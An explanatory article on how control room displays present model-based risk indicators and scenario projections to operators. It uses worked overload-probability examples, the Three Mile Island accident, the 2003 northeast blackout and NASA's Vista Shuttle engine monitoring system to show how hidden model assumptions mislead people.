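# Showing Model-Based Risk Indicators and Alternative Scenarios to Control Room Operators

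## What operators see and what the model assumes

In a control room, a few people supervise a large technical system they cannot see directly, such as an electricity grid, a chemical plant, a railway or an ambulance service. Grid operators watch frequency, voltages and the power flowing on each line, and correct any that drift. They ask one power station to produce more and another less, open or close switches, and in an emergency cut power to some customers. They spend much of a shift watching and preparing for events that will probably not happen.

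Control room displays long showed mainly sensor readings, but they increasingly also show the output of predictive models. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from ERCOT, the company that runs most of the Texas grid, describes machine learning tools that could give real-time operators insights and recommendations to help them decide faster in critical moments. A decision support system is software that informs or advises an operator, who still makes the decision. Its output may be a risk indicator, which is a number, colour or alert that a model derives from data to show how likely or how near an unwanted event is. It may also be a scenario projection, which is a model's prediction of how the system will develop under stated conditions, such as a particular weather forecast or operator action.

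Risk indicators and alternative scenarios are model outputs, not observations. Both depend on model assumptions, meaning anything the model takes as given, and an operator who does not know these assumptions cannot tell when the output has stopped being useful. An interface addresses this problem through cognitive mediation, which turns model output into something an operator can understand, question and act on.

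### Measurements, alarms and risk indicators

A measurement describes present conditions. If a meter reads 430 megawatts (MW) for the flow on a line, the meter may be faulty, but a second meter can show whether it is.

An ordinary alarm compares a measurement with a limit. The International Society of Automation's technical report *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022) defines an alarm as a signal of "an equipment malfunction, process deviation, or abnormal condition requiring a timely response". The simplest type, the absolute alarm, goes off when a reading passes its setpoint. Even this involves some processing, since built-in delays can keep an alarm active after the condition has ended. Still, an operator who hears a high-flow alarm knows roughly what has happened and which gauge to check.

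A warning about the next two hours fits this scheme badly because nothing abnormal has happened yet. As exida's *When is an alarm not an alarm* explains, the industry standard has a looser category, the alert, for abnormal conditions that call for assessment or action but don't meet the criteria for an alarm. But an alert still requires an abnormal condition, and the standard defines alerts without giving guidance on how to handle them. ISA lists predictive alarming among its advanced methods.

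Operators also cannot check a 5% chance of overload against a gauge. Waiting to see whether the line overloads does not help much either, because a single outcome is compatible with almost any forecast. Only a long record can show whether the indicator is well calibrated, meaning that overloads follow on about 5% of the occasions when it reads 5%. Operators distort that record when they act on a high reading and prevent the overload, which makes the forecast look too pessimistic.

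### From sensor data to a coloured symbol

Suppose a line can carry 500 MW and a model forecasts a flow of 450 MW two hours from now. Suppose also that the forecast errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 30 MW. The chance that the flow exceeds the limit is then

P(overload) = 1 − Φ((500 − 450) / 30) = 1 − Φ(1.67) ≈ 4.8%,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The software compares the result with an alert threshold of 5% and draws a green symbol; at 5% or above it would draw an amber one. These figures are invented, but the form is common. *Chance Constrained Optimal Power Flow* (2012), which sets out a method for planning generation so that overloads stay rare, likewise takes the average renewable output as known from the forecast and treats the deviations as independent, with zero mean and a known standard deviation.

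The model first assumes that its inputs are valid. It needs current flows and a record of which lines and switches are in service. If a meter reads low, or the database still lists a line as in service ten minutes after it went out, the model will compute a chance of overload anyway, and the number will not look odd.

The model also assumes that present conditions resemble the data it was trained on. The 30 MW spread summarizes past errors. *Robust Probabilistic Analysis of Transmission Power Systems based on Equivalent Circuit Formulation* (2018) draws on an analysis of four years of French load forecasts, in which errors one hour ahead were close to normally distributed, while errors over days and months had more complicated distributions. A normal curve is therefore a fair choice for a short-range indicator on an ordinary day. It may be less suitable during a severe storm, because the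 record may contain few similar storms.

The assumed shape of the distribution can even change the order of lines on a priority list. *Ranking transmission lines by overload probability using the empirical rate function* (2020) tested several ranking methods on a 39-bus test network, a standard model grid, and favoured one that makes no assumption about this shape. The other methods either counted past overloads or used the wrong distribution. When overloads are very rare, many lines will have a count of zero, so counting cannot rank them against each other.

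The limit of 500 MW is also an assumption. Wind and cool air carry heat away from a line, so its capacity changes with the weather. Kim, Dvorkin and Kim (2025), in *Probabilistic Dynamic Line Rating with Line Graph Convolutional LSTM*, forecast this capacity as a range of probabilities and reported better reliability and lower costs than with single-value forecasts. They tested the method on a synthetic Texas grid. With this approach, the display compares one forecast with another.

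Someone also has to define the event whose probability is being estimated. *Chance Constrained Optimal Power Flow* explains that a line above its limit heats gradually and may sag towards trees or other lines. The longer it stays too hot, the more likely it is to trip, perhaps after some minutes. *Probabilistic Modeling and Simulation of Transmission Line Temperatures under Fluctuating Power Flows* (2014) found that a steady-state calculation, which assumes that temperature responds to current without delay, significantly overestimated the probability of high line temperatures.

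The estimated risk of failure in the first moments after a disturbance can depend heavily on how failure is defined. *Same worst case, different risk* (2026) applied sudden kicks to the frequency of simulated grids. On the same grid, half of the kicks caused a failure at an energy of 248 kilojoules when any overload counted, 300 kilojoules when the overload had to last 0.1 seconds, and 538 kilojoules when it had to last 0.2 seconds.

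*Counterfactual Screening of Rare Secondary Overloads in Power Grids* (2026) defines its indicator for a line as the probability that the line accumulates more than γ seconds above its flow limit, so γ = 0 gives the probability of any overload. The version for the whole network adds up the seconds across all lines, so two lines above their limits for the same five seconds contribute ten. *Real-Time Dynamic N-1 Screening* (2026) combines thermal limits, fault duration and swings in phase angle into one continuous indicator. A designer could label any of these "overload risk", and an operator would be unable to tell which one was displayed.

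The time span is also ambiguous. The calculation above gives the chance of an overload at one moment, two hours ahead, but an operator will probably read it as the chance at any time within two hours. If there are eight quarter-hourly checks, each with a 4.8% chance of overload, the chance of at least one overload is still 4.8% if the forecast errors rise and fall together, but 1 − 0.952⁸, or about 32%, if they are independent. The actual chance is between these two figures because a forecast error usually persists from one check to the next.

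Turning the percentage into a colour requires an alert threshold, which implies assumptions about costs. If shifting generation costs €10,000 and reliably prevents an overload that would cost €200,000, acting pays on average when the overload probability P satisfies P × 200,000 > 10,000, so the threshold is 10,000 / 200,000 = 5%. If an overload costs twice as much, the threshold falls to 2.5%, and a symbol for a probability between 2.5% and 5% turns amber although nothing on the grid has changed. An engineer or a vendor may have chosen these cost figures years earlier. For rare events, a low threshold brings many false alerts.

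Finally, the model makes an assumption about what the operator will do. The forecast of 450 MW may assume that nobody intervenes, or it may include a transfer of generation that the operator has planned but not yet carried out. The problem is harder for a model trained on historical records. If operators always relieved the line when it was heavily loaded, the records will contain few overloads at heavy load, and a model that doesn't account for these interventions will learn that heavy load is safe. Its low risk estimate then means that the line is safe provided the operator does what earlier operators did, but an operator could easily take it to mean that no action is needed.

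The table changes one assumption at a time in the invented example.

| Change to the example | Chance of overload | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | Green |
| True flow is 10 MW higher than the meter reading implies | 9.1% | Amber |
| Unfamiliar weather widens the error spread to 40 MW | 10.6% | Amber |
| Hot, still air lowers the limit to 480 MW | 15.9% | Amber |
| Only flows above 525 MW count as overloads | 0.6% | Green |
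| Any of eight quarter-hours counts | 4.8% to 32% | Green or amber |
| An overload costs twice as much | 4.8% | Amber |
| Operator moves 20 MW to other lines | 1.0% | Green |

An operator who sees only "5%" cannot see any of these assumptions, and adding "within two hours" gives only the time span. If the display shows only a colour, the operator cannot see the percentage either. With a single threshold at 5%, a rise from 4.9% to 5.1% changes the colour, but a rise from 5.1% to 40% does not. The colour also includes a judgement about what is worth acting on, although it looks like a fact about the line.

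### Situation awareness and its measures

An operator's understanding of the system is usually called situation awareness. The standard definition, from the human factors researcher Mica Endsley, has three levels. The first is perception of the relevant elements, such as seeing that the flow is 430 MW and rising. The second is comprehension, such as knowing that the rise comes from a wind farm and that the parallel line is out for repair. The third is projection, an estimate of what will happen next if the wind holds. A risk indicator supplies a finished projection, so an operator can have the projection without the comprehension needed to recognize when it is wrong.

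Researchers commonly measure situation awareness in three ways. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter freezes a simulation at unannounced moments, blanks the screens and asks operators questions such as which line is closest to its limit. The score is the share of answers that match the simulator's state. In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the experimenter asks questions while operators work with the displays still visible, and records whether the answers are correct and how long they take. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), participants finish the task and then rate their understanding of the situation, the demands on their attention and the attention they had to spare. The score is understanding − (demand − supply).

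SAGAT, SPAM and SART can disagree without any of them being faulty. An operator who knows where to find details on the screen but hasn't memorized them may do badly on SAGAT, which tests memory, and well on SPAM. An operator who misses an important change will not know it and may give themselves a high SART score. SART scores also fall when the work is demanding, even if the operator understood everything. A claim that a display improved situation awareness is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used, and papers do not always describe the measures carefully. *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms* (Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta, 2025) groups SPAM with SART as a subjective tool for perceived awareness, although SPAM scores answers against the facts.

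Measuring operators' awareness separately is worth the effort because it helps avoid circular reasoning. Without a separate measure, an investigator may infer from a wrong action that the operator had lost awareness, then cite the lost awareness to explain the action.

### Monitoring, taking over and following advice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how automation affects the people who supervise it. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied process control, argued that automation makes operators less able to do either.

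Taking over control requires skill, which decays without practice. It also requires a current picture of the process, which takes time to build. Operators who controlled plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has only been monitoring must act on minimal information when something has gone wrong and the task is harder than usual.

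Even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms can do the monitoring instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails. Bainbridge saw a deeper problem when a computer makes the decisions because it is faster and weighs more factors than a person can. She called monitoring such a computer "an impossible task". The operator cannot check in real time whether it is following its rules, and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable, even though the designers have already found human judgement inadequate for those decisions.

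The argument applies fairly directly to risk indicators. A model computes the chance of overload from thousands of inputs because no operator could. Where operators must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, Bainbridge recommended that the computer use methods and criteria they can follow, at a pace they can follow, even if that makes it somewhat less efficient. Her short paper argues from earlier studies and examples and reports no new experiment. Its main subject is automatic control, which removes more of the operator's practice than advice does, but she also thought that people who follow advice get no practice in thinking and react more slowly than people who work out the actions themselves.

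Later researchers gave names to the problems that she described:

- Complacency is insufficient checking of automation that has worked well so far. An operator whose indicator has been right for months stops looking at the line flows.
- Automation bias appears in the decision itself. The operator favours automated advice over contrary evidence, for example by shifting generation on an amber symbol when the live readings show no problem, or misses a developing overload because no symbol has changed.
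- The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of awareness and skill that makes it hard to take over from automation.

An operator's exposure to these problems may depend on which part of the work the software does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided automation into four stages: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. Each stage can have a low or high level of automation. On the power line, collecting and filtering meter readings is information acquisition, and computing the 4.8% is information analysis. Recommending that 20 MW be moved is decision and action selection, and moving it without being asked is action implementation. The degree of automation is how much of this work the system does across all four stages. The scheme is useful for sorting designs, though Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such models describe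 how operators behave in complex systems.

A coloured symbol is hard to classify in the scheme. It resembles information analysis, but it is also partly decision selection because its threshold and cost weights encode a judgement about when to act.

### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Operators should not simply trust such tools less. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice and distinguishes three things that researchers often conflate. Trust is an attitude, which a questionnaire can record. Reliance is behaviour, namely whether the person takes the advice. Reliance is appropriate when the person can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and acts on the difference. Over-reliance then means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. The three need not change together,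 since an operator may distrust a tool and still have to use it. Trust calibration is a separate concept, the match between a person's trust and the tool's actual reliability.

Ten of the 22 studies assessed only final decisions, which can't show whether a person recognised good advice or happened to agree with it. Another ten used a pair of measures that require people to make a first judgement before they see the advice. Relative AI reliance measures how often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice, and relative self-reliance measures how often people who start out right keep their answer when the advice is wrong. If an operator accepts every recommendation from a tool that is right 90 times in 100, 90% of the final decisions are correct, but relative self-reliance is zero because the operator abandons every correct first judgement that the tool wrongly contradicts. The remaining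 two studies assessed whether the technology's influence on the person's decision was beneficial or harmful.

These measures are hard to apply to control rooms, where an indicator usually stays on the display throughout a shift and the operator may never form a first judgement without it. Of the 22 studies, 20 also used novices and seven used simulated AI, which limits how far the review's findings on design apply. Raees and Papangelis list forcing people to think before they accept advice among the methods that helped. They list displays of the AI's uncertainty under "no effect", but based on a single study.

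### How much to show

The obvious remedy for hidden assumptions is to display them. Designers use "transparency" to mean the extent to which a display shows what the system is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. For the power line, a display could show the age of the data, the definition of an overload and the range of the forecast. A what-if display also lets the operator change an action or a condition, such as moving 20 MW, and see the projected result.

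All of this takes time to read, and a grid operator is responsible for many lines. Bainbridge cites an experiment by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have often found that explanations cause over-reliance. Detail that exposes a bad assumption can therefore also overload operators or lead them to trust the output too much. Which effect dominates has to be tested, and probably depends on how much time operators have and whether they can do anything about the assumption once they see it.

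There is little direct evidence from control rooms. Mancuso and colleagues searched four databases in May 2025 for work on operators and AI-based decision support, found 81 relevant publications and analysed 25 recent ones in depth. Of those 25, 20 addressed situation awareness, 12 trust and seven explainability, and only three addressed all of them. Eleven involved users in the assessment, and three of these also involved them in the design. Studies often measured trust simply by asking participants in a questionnaire how much they trusted the system's suggestions. The reviewers could not obtain eight of the texts, and their search terms required a mention of artificial intelligence, so they may well have missed older experiments on conventional automation.

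## Three Mile Island and the 2003 blackout: displays that hid their basis

Hidden assumptions caused trouble long before control rooms used machine learning. In 1979 an indicator light misled operators at Three Mile Island for more than two hours. In 2003 grid operators in northern Ohio worked for about an hour and a half without realizing that their alarms had stopped. Official investigators reconstructed both accidents almost minute by minute, so we can compare what the displays showed with what was happening.

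### The valve light at Three Mile Island

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, pumps pushed water through each reactor's core under high pressure, so it carried heat away without boiling. A tank called the pressurizer, which held water with steam above it, controlled the pressure. If the pressure rose too far, a relief valve on top of the tank opened.

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of Unit 2 stopped. The reactor water, which the steam generators normally cooled, heated up and expanded, and the relief valve opened as designed. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, but decaying radioactive material in the core kept producing heat. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

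A light on the control panel led the operators to believe that the valve had closed. The light was on only while the valve was receiving the electric power that opened it, and it had gone out when that power went off. According to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. The valve normally closed when it received this signal, so the light was a reasonable guide except when the valve stuck. But the commission also found that the plant had installed the light because the valve had stuck open a year earlier.

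The operators also had to infer whether water covered the core. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that the vessel holding the core had no water-level instrument because it was always full in normal operation. Staff assumed that the core was covered as long as the water level in the pressurizer was high enough. That assumption failed once falling pressure let water boil in the reactor. Steam pushed water from the reactor into the pressurizer, so the pressurizer instrument correctly showed a rising level while the plant was losing water.

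Their training made the mistake worse. They had learned never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because the pressure then becomes hard to control. Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. About two and a half minutes later, an operator shut one pump down and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

Several readings contradicted the light. Under one plant procedure, a temperature of 200°F in the drain pipe below the valve indicated that the valve was open, and the recorded temperature reached 285°F. But the crew knew that a valve had been leaking slightly, had seen readings near 200°F on ordinary days, and expected the pipe to stay hot for a while after the valve had opened. At 4:11 an alarm signalled high water in the reactor building's sump, and the temperature and pressure in the building rose. Shortly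 after 5:00 the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam as well as water, and the operators turned them off to prevent damage. About 100 alarms had sounded in the first few minutes, and one operator later told the commission that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away because it gave him no useful information.

The operators closed a backup valve at 6:22 but did not turn the emergency pumps back up for almost another hour. By then up to two-thirds of the core had been above the water, and part of it melted. The NRC calls the accident the most serious in the history of US commercial nuclear power, although the small radioactive releases had no detectable health effects.

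### State estimation and contingency analysis

Grid operators depend on computed values far more than the crew at Three Mile Island did. Meters cover only part of a large network, and their readings never agree perfectly. A state estimator is software that computes the likely state of the whole grid from these readings. *August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's final report on the 2003 accident, explains that the software combines the readings with a mathematical model of the network, including a record of which lines are in service. It then estimates the voltage at each connection point and the flow on each line.

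The usual method is to find the state x that minimizes

J(x) = Σ [(zᵢ − hᵢ(x)) / σᵢ]²,

where zᵢ is a meter reading, hᵢ(x) is the reading the model predicts for state x, and σᵢ is the typical error of that meter.

Suppose two identical lines run between the same two substations, so each carries half the power. Two equally accurate meters measure the total power and the power on the first line, and they read 400 MW and 198 MW. The software's best estimate is 199.6 MW per line, which misses the readings by 0.8 and 1.6 MW. The second line then trips (disconnects automatically), and the first line carries all 400 MW. If the software still lists both lines as in service, its best estimate is 240 MW per line, which misses the two readings by 80 and 160 MW. A wrong record of which lines are in service usually produces a large mismatch like this, and the software may report a high error or fail to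 reach a solution.

Contingency analysis uses the estimated state of the grid to predict what would happen if one more element failed. The software removes a line or generator from the model, recalculates the flows, checks for overloads, and then repeats the process for the next element. Each result is a scenario projection, such as "if line A trips, line B will exceed its limit". The North American rules in 2003 required operators to keep the grid able to survive the loss of any single element, and to restore that margin within 30 minutes of a loss. Contingency analysis let operators check whether the grid had this margin, but errors in the state estimate could make the results wrong.

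### The afternoon of 14 August 2003

The utility FirstEnergy ran the grid in northern Ohio. Its reliability coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), monitored the wider region of 37 control areas. Both lost important software that afternoon, for unrelated reasons.

At about 12:15, MISO's state estimator produced a solution with an unacceptably large mismatch because it listed an out-of-service line as in service. An analyst corrected the line's status and obtained a good estimate at 13:00 and a contingency analysis at 13:07. While looking for the cause of the mismatch, he had switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, and he forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch.

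Nobody discovered this until about 14:40. By then the Stuart-Atlanta line in southern Ohio had tripped, and the estimator, which did not receive the line's status automatically, could not reach a solution. A MISO operator mistakenly told the engineer that the line was in service, and the engineer spent about 20 minutes trying to make the model fit. At around 15:30, a call to PJM, the neighbouring coordinator, confirmed that the line was out. Its loss had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's grid. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that the loss mattered only because it helped to disable the estimator.

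At FirstEnergy, the alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14 while processing an alarm. The rest of the control system generally went on collecting valid data and sending it to MISO and to American Electric Power, the utility to the south. When the main server failed at 14:41, the alarm program moved to the backup server, still stalled, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main server at 15:08, and their diagnostics confirmed that all the expected programs were running, including the alarm program, which was still frozen. The technicians did not ask the operators whether alarms were arriving. While both servers were down, the control room's paper charts kept scrolling and the pens drew the last valid value as a flat line. The investigators found no indication that any operator noticed or reported the flat lines.

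The table sets these failures beside the main losses on the grid.

| Time | Grid | MISO's state estimator | FirstEnergy's alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:31 | A large generator on Lake Erie shuts down | Automatic runs off | Working |
| 14:02 | Stuart-Atlanta line trips | Automatic runs off | Working |
| 15:05 | Harding-Chamberlin line trips at 44% of its rating | No valid solution | Stalled |
| 15:32 | Hanna-Juniper line trips at 88% | No valid solution | Stalled |
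| 15:41 | Star-South Canton line trips for the last time, at 93% | Solved; contingency analysis run by hand | Stalled |
| 16:06 | Sammis-Star line trips and the blackout spreads | Automatic since 16:04 | Stalled |

FirstEnergy's operators received warnings by telephone. AEP, a neighbouring utility, called at 14:32 to ask about a brief trip of the Star-South Canton line, and again at 15:19 to confirm it. FirstEnergy replied that it had received no alarms and saw no problem. This looks like automation bias, since the operators gave the absence of an alarm more weight than AEP's direct evidence. It also affected AEP, which decided a minute after the second call to treat the data from its own substation as a fluke.

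MISO had another tool, which monitored selected groups of lines. It kept running, but its model did not include the loss of Harding-Chamberlin, so it predicted no overload if Hanna-Juniper failed next. In fact, losing Hanna-Juniper would have pushed a third line above its emergency limit. The Task Force describes MISO's contingency analysis as effectively out of service until 16:04, but elsewhere reports that it showed several hundred violations at around 15:00, some of them on FirstEnergy's grid. If both statements are right, the operators had a long list of warnings that they had little reason to believe.

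### Displays that would have exposed the faults

The valve light presented an inference as a measurement. A sensor on the valve would have been the best remedy. Without one, the panel could still have shown two separate entries, "close signal: sent" and "valve position: not measured", so that operators knew to determine the position another way. The panel should also have shown the drain pipe temperature next to those entries, along with its usual value. A reading of 285°F is ambiguous to someone who knows that the pipe always runs hot, but less so beside a normal reading of 198°F. The NRC lists improved instruments and controls among the changes that followed the accident, and later nuclear displays went much further in showing operators the state of the process.

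On a grid display, the equivalent is to mark each value as measured, estimated or entered by hand. Percentages also need their basis shown. FirstEnergy used an emergency rating of 1,310 megavolt-amperes (MVA) for the Sammis-Star line, while MISO, PJM and AEP used 1,076. A flow of 1,200 MVA would have appeared as 92% in FirstEnergy's control room and 112% in the others. At 15:56 PJM called FirstEnergy to say it thought the line was over its emergency limit, and FirstEnergy could not confirm this. The Task Force does not attribute that disagreement to the ratings, but a display that showed the rating beside the percentage would have let the two operators rule out a difference in ratings in seconds.

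MISO and FirstEnergy had a different problem. A stopped or invalid model looked the same as a quiet system. An empty list of alarms or predicted overloads can mean that the software checked and found nothing, or that it did not check. A status line can show operators which is true. At 14:30, MISO's could have read "last valid contingency analysis 13:07, 83 minutes ago; automatic runs off". Old results should also fade or disappear after a set time, and a chart that has lost its data should show a gap instead of a flat line.

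MISO's line-monitoring tool was running on a wrong record of the network, and showing the time of the last run would not have exposed that fault. To expose it, the display has to compare the model with current measurements and show how large the mismatch is and where it is worst. In the example with two lines, a mismatch of 160 MW would give an operator reason to distrust the estimate, however recent it was.

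FirstEnergy's failed restart shows that checking whether a program is running is not enough. A better check sends a test alarm through the whole chain every minute or so and warns the operator if it doesn't arrive. The check should run on separate equipment, since the stalled program had also disabled the backup server.

Parts of this are now mandatory. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the grid, and its *TOP-010-1(i)* requires transmission operators to have a monitor that notifies them when the alarm processor fails. NERC places the same duty on reliability coordinators, MISO's role in 2003. The *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives "heartbeat" and "watchdog" programs as examples of such monitors. It also says that each operator's procedures must describe how control room staff will see the quality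 of an analysis, which may be judged by its mismatch with real-time data or by whether it reached a solution.

Status displays can also fail if they report trouble too often, because people who see "no valid solution" every day will probably stop reacting to it. MISO regarded its estimator and contingency analysis as still under development that summer. FirstEnergy's alarms had failed before, and one staff member told investigators he was not surprised that they failed again.

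### Training, staffing and maintenance

One could argue that displays had little to do with these accidents. At Three Mile Island, the operators could have kept the accident minor by leaving the emergency pumps on, and other investigations named operator error as the fundamental cause. The Kemeny Commission agreed that the pumps would have prevented the accident but denied that this explained it, and pointed to the factors that had confused the operators. It still concluded, as quoted in Physics Today, that the main causes were "people-related problems and not equipment problems". It found the training deficient, and the operators had never been trained specifically on the danger of water boiling in the core.

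Even an accurate display may not be enough. Two lights on the same control panel correctly indicated that valves on the emergency water lines to the steam generators were closed. A maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other. Eight minutes passed before anyone opened the valves. The delay had no significant effect on the outcome, but it added to the confusion.

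The objection is stronger for the blackout. The Harding-Chamberlin, Hanna-Juniper and Star-South Canton lines were all loaded below their emergency ratings when they tripped, because they touched trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. The models assumed that the space under the lines was clear. Investigators calculated that just before 15:05 the grid could have survived any one of more than 800 possible failures, so a perfectly working display would have given no warning of the first line loss.

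Immediately afterwards, a valid contingency analysis would have shown that the grid could no longer survive the loss of Hanna-Juniper, 26 minutes before that line tripped. FirstEnergy had its own contingency analysis, which was probably running, but nobody consulted it all afternoon. The technicians knew that the servers had failed but did not tell the operators. Operators with related duties sat across the hall from each other, kept separate handwritten logs and rarely shared what callers had told them. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) also faulted the operators, who went more than 90 minutes without a new alarm before suspecting that the alarm software had failed.

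Operators would also have had to act on the danger once they knew about it. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force estimated that cutting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis-Star line tripped could have averted the wider blackout. But FirstEnergy's operators had no simulator training in emergencies, and MISO had no signed agreement giving it authority over FirstEnergy.

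In Ohio, training, staffing and maintenance therefore mattered at least as much as the displays, and probably more. At Three Mile Island the causes are harder to separate, because the operators misread the plant in the way their training had prepared them to. Two accidents reconstructed in hindsight cannot show how much each cause contributed. In both cases, the display faults delayed the search for the problem. A working monitor could have alerted FirstEnergy's operators to their dead alarms about 50 minutes before Harding-Chamberlin tripped. They would then have had to search many screens by hand for signs of trouble. The Task Force thought this possible but difficult, and the operators had little preparation for it.

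## NASA Mission Control: choosing which model results to display

FirstEnergy's operators had about an hour between their first line loss and the spread of the blackout. A flight controller in Houston could have far less time if a Space Shuttle engine failed while firing. In 1991, engineers from NASA and the aerospace company Rockwell began the Vista project with the computer scientist Eric Horvitz to help controllers find the readings that mattered. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 1995) describes software that estimated the probability of each possible engine fault, and proposes a way to calculate which information is worth showing. The calculation uses the same model that diagnoses the fault, so a mistake in the model can affect both the diagnosis and what the operator sees.

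### Monitoring the Shuttle's engines

The Shuttle fired two large engines, the orbital maneuvering system, to enter orbit, change orbit and begin its return to Earth. In each engine, helium kept tanks of fuel and oxidizer under pressure, and valves opened to let the two mix and burn. Controllers watched tank pressures and temperatures, electrical readings and the change in the Shuttle's speed, along with data from three groups of smaller thrusters.

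If something went wrong during a firing, or "burn", the controllers had to decide whether to continue, stop or switch to a backup configuration. Continuing with a faulty engine could destroy the engine or the whole Shuttle. Stopping too early could force the crew to ditch in the ocean or miss a chance to re-enter the atmosphere.

Before Vista, one crowded screen showed all the engines and thrusters in a fixed layout. To see a trend, controllers called up another screen with a large table of numbers. Barry, Horvitz and colleagues report in *Vista Goes Online* that an experienced controller could diagnose most faults fairly easily when the sensors worked. Diagnosis became much harder when an earlier failure had disabled many of the main sensors, as often happened.

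### From sensor readings to fault probabilities

Vista's model was a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. Low helium pressure, for example, makes a low reading likely on both of the tank's pressure sensors, but a broken sensor can also read low. The software uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each fault from the readings.

Suppose that a helium leak has a prior probability of 1%. If there is a leak, each sensor reads low 95% of the time. If there is no leak, each reads low by mistake 5% of the time. One low reading then raises the probability of a leak to

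(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 16%.

If the second sensor also reads low, the probability rises to 78%. If it reads normal, the probability falls back to 1%, and a faulty first sensor becomes by far the more likely explanation. These numbers are invented, but the Vista networks did include sensor failures in some detail. Experts knew, for instance, that a rising reading suggests a bad sensor when the real quantity can only fall. A network of this kind could have weighed the valve light at Three Mile Island against the hot drain pipe, if its designers had included a stuck valve.

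The 78% also depends on the two sensors failing independently. If one faulty power supply can make both read low, the probability of a leak is lower than 78%. The prior probabilities in Vista came from a survey of all the flight controllers who monitored these burns, so they reflected expert opinion more than observed failure rates.

### What the controllers saw

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach to the Display of Information for Time-Critical Decisions* (Horvitz, Ruokangas and colleagues) describes the first prototype, Vista-I. Each engine or thruster group had its own panel in a fixed position. When the probability that an engine was normal fell below a threshold, the engine's green button turned red and its panel expanded to show more readings. Two lists of possible faults appeared beside the panel. One ranked the faults by likelihood, and the other by likelihood multiplied by the harm that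 delay would cause, so an unlikely fault that needed a very fast response could come first. Clicking on a fault brought up the relevant trend graphs.

Vista-II, the version that went into service, kept conventional displays of raw readings and added bar charts of the fault probabilities. Another bar chart compared four actions: continue, stop, and two backup configurations. Its values came from a table that rated each action for each fault. Barry and colleagues say these ratings reflected the "gut feeling" of experienced controllers. Controllers told the software whether the burn was critical and which backups still worked, because the best action depended on both.

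Controllers could also set two thresholds, shown as 0.50 and 0.80 in a sample settings window. Above the lower threshold, the software replaced a short summary of fault groups with the full list of faults. Above the higher one, it stopped updating the diagnosis. The designers added this freeze because some faults look convincing at first but start to resemble something else as the readings change, and they considered the first pattern the better guide.

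### The expected value of revealed information

A threshold on fault probability takes no account of what the operator will do with the information. Horvitz and Barry proposed to judge a display by whether it leads to a better action. This requires a utility for each combination of action and fault, meaning a number for how good the outcome would be. Here are invented utilities for a valve that may be leaking:

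| Action | Leak | No leak |
|---|---|---|
| Shut the valve | 80 | 60 |
| Leave it open | 0 | 100 |

Let E be the readings on the screen, e some extra readings that the software could add, and F the full set of readings available to the software. An operator who sees only E, and reasons as the model does, picks the action with the highest expected utility:

A*(E) = the action A that maximizes Σⱼ u(A, Hⱼ) p(Hⱼ | E),

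where the Hⱼ are the possible states of the system (here "leak" and "no leak") and u(A, Hⱼ) is the utility of action A in state Hⱼ. The software then scores that choice with the probabilities it computes from everything it knows:

EU(E) = Σⱼ u(A*(E), Hⱼ) p(Hⱼ | F).

The expected value of revealed information (EVRI) is the improvement in this score when the screen also shows e:

EVRI = EU(E + e) − EU(E).

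Suppose the readings on the screen imply a 10% chance of a leak. Leaving the valve open is then worth 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 100 = 90, and shutting it is worth 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 60 = 62, so the operator leaves it open. But the full set of readings implies a 60% chance, which makes shutting the valve worth 72 and leaving it open worth 40. If seeing the extra readings would raise the operator's estimate to 60%, showing them is worth 72 − 40 = 32.

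The two actions are equally good when the chance of a leak is one third. If the extra readings raised the estimated chance only from 10% to 30%, the operator would still leave the valve open and the EVRI would be zero. This is a limitation, because an operator who knows that the risk has tripled may watch the tank more closely or prepare a backup, and a calculation that covers only the immediate choice leaves out the value of those steps.

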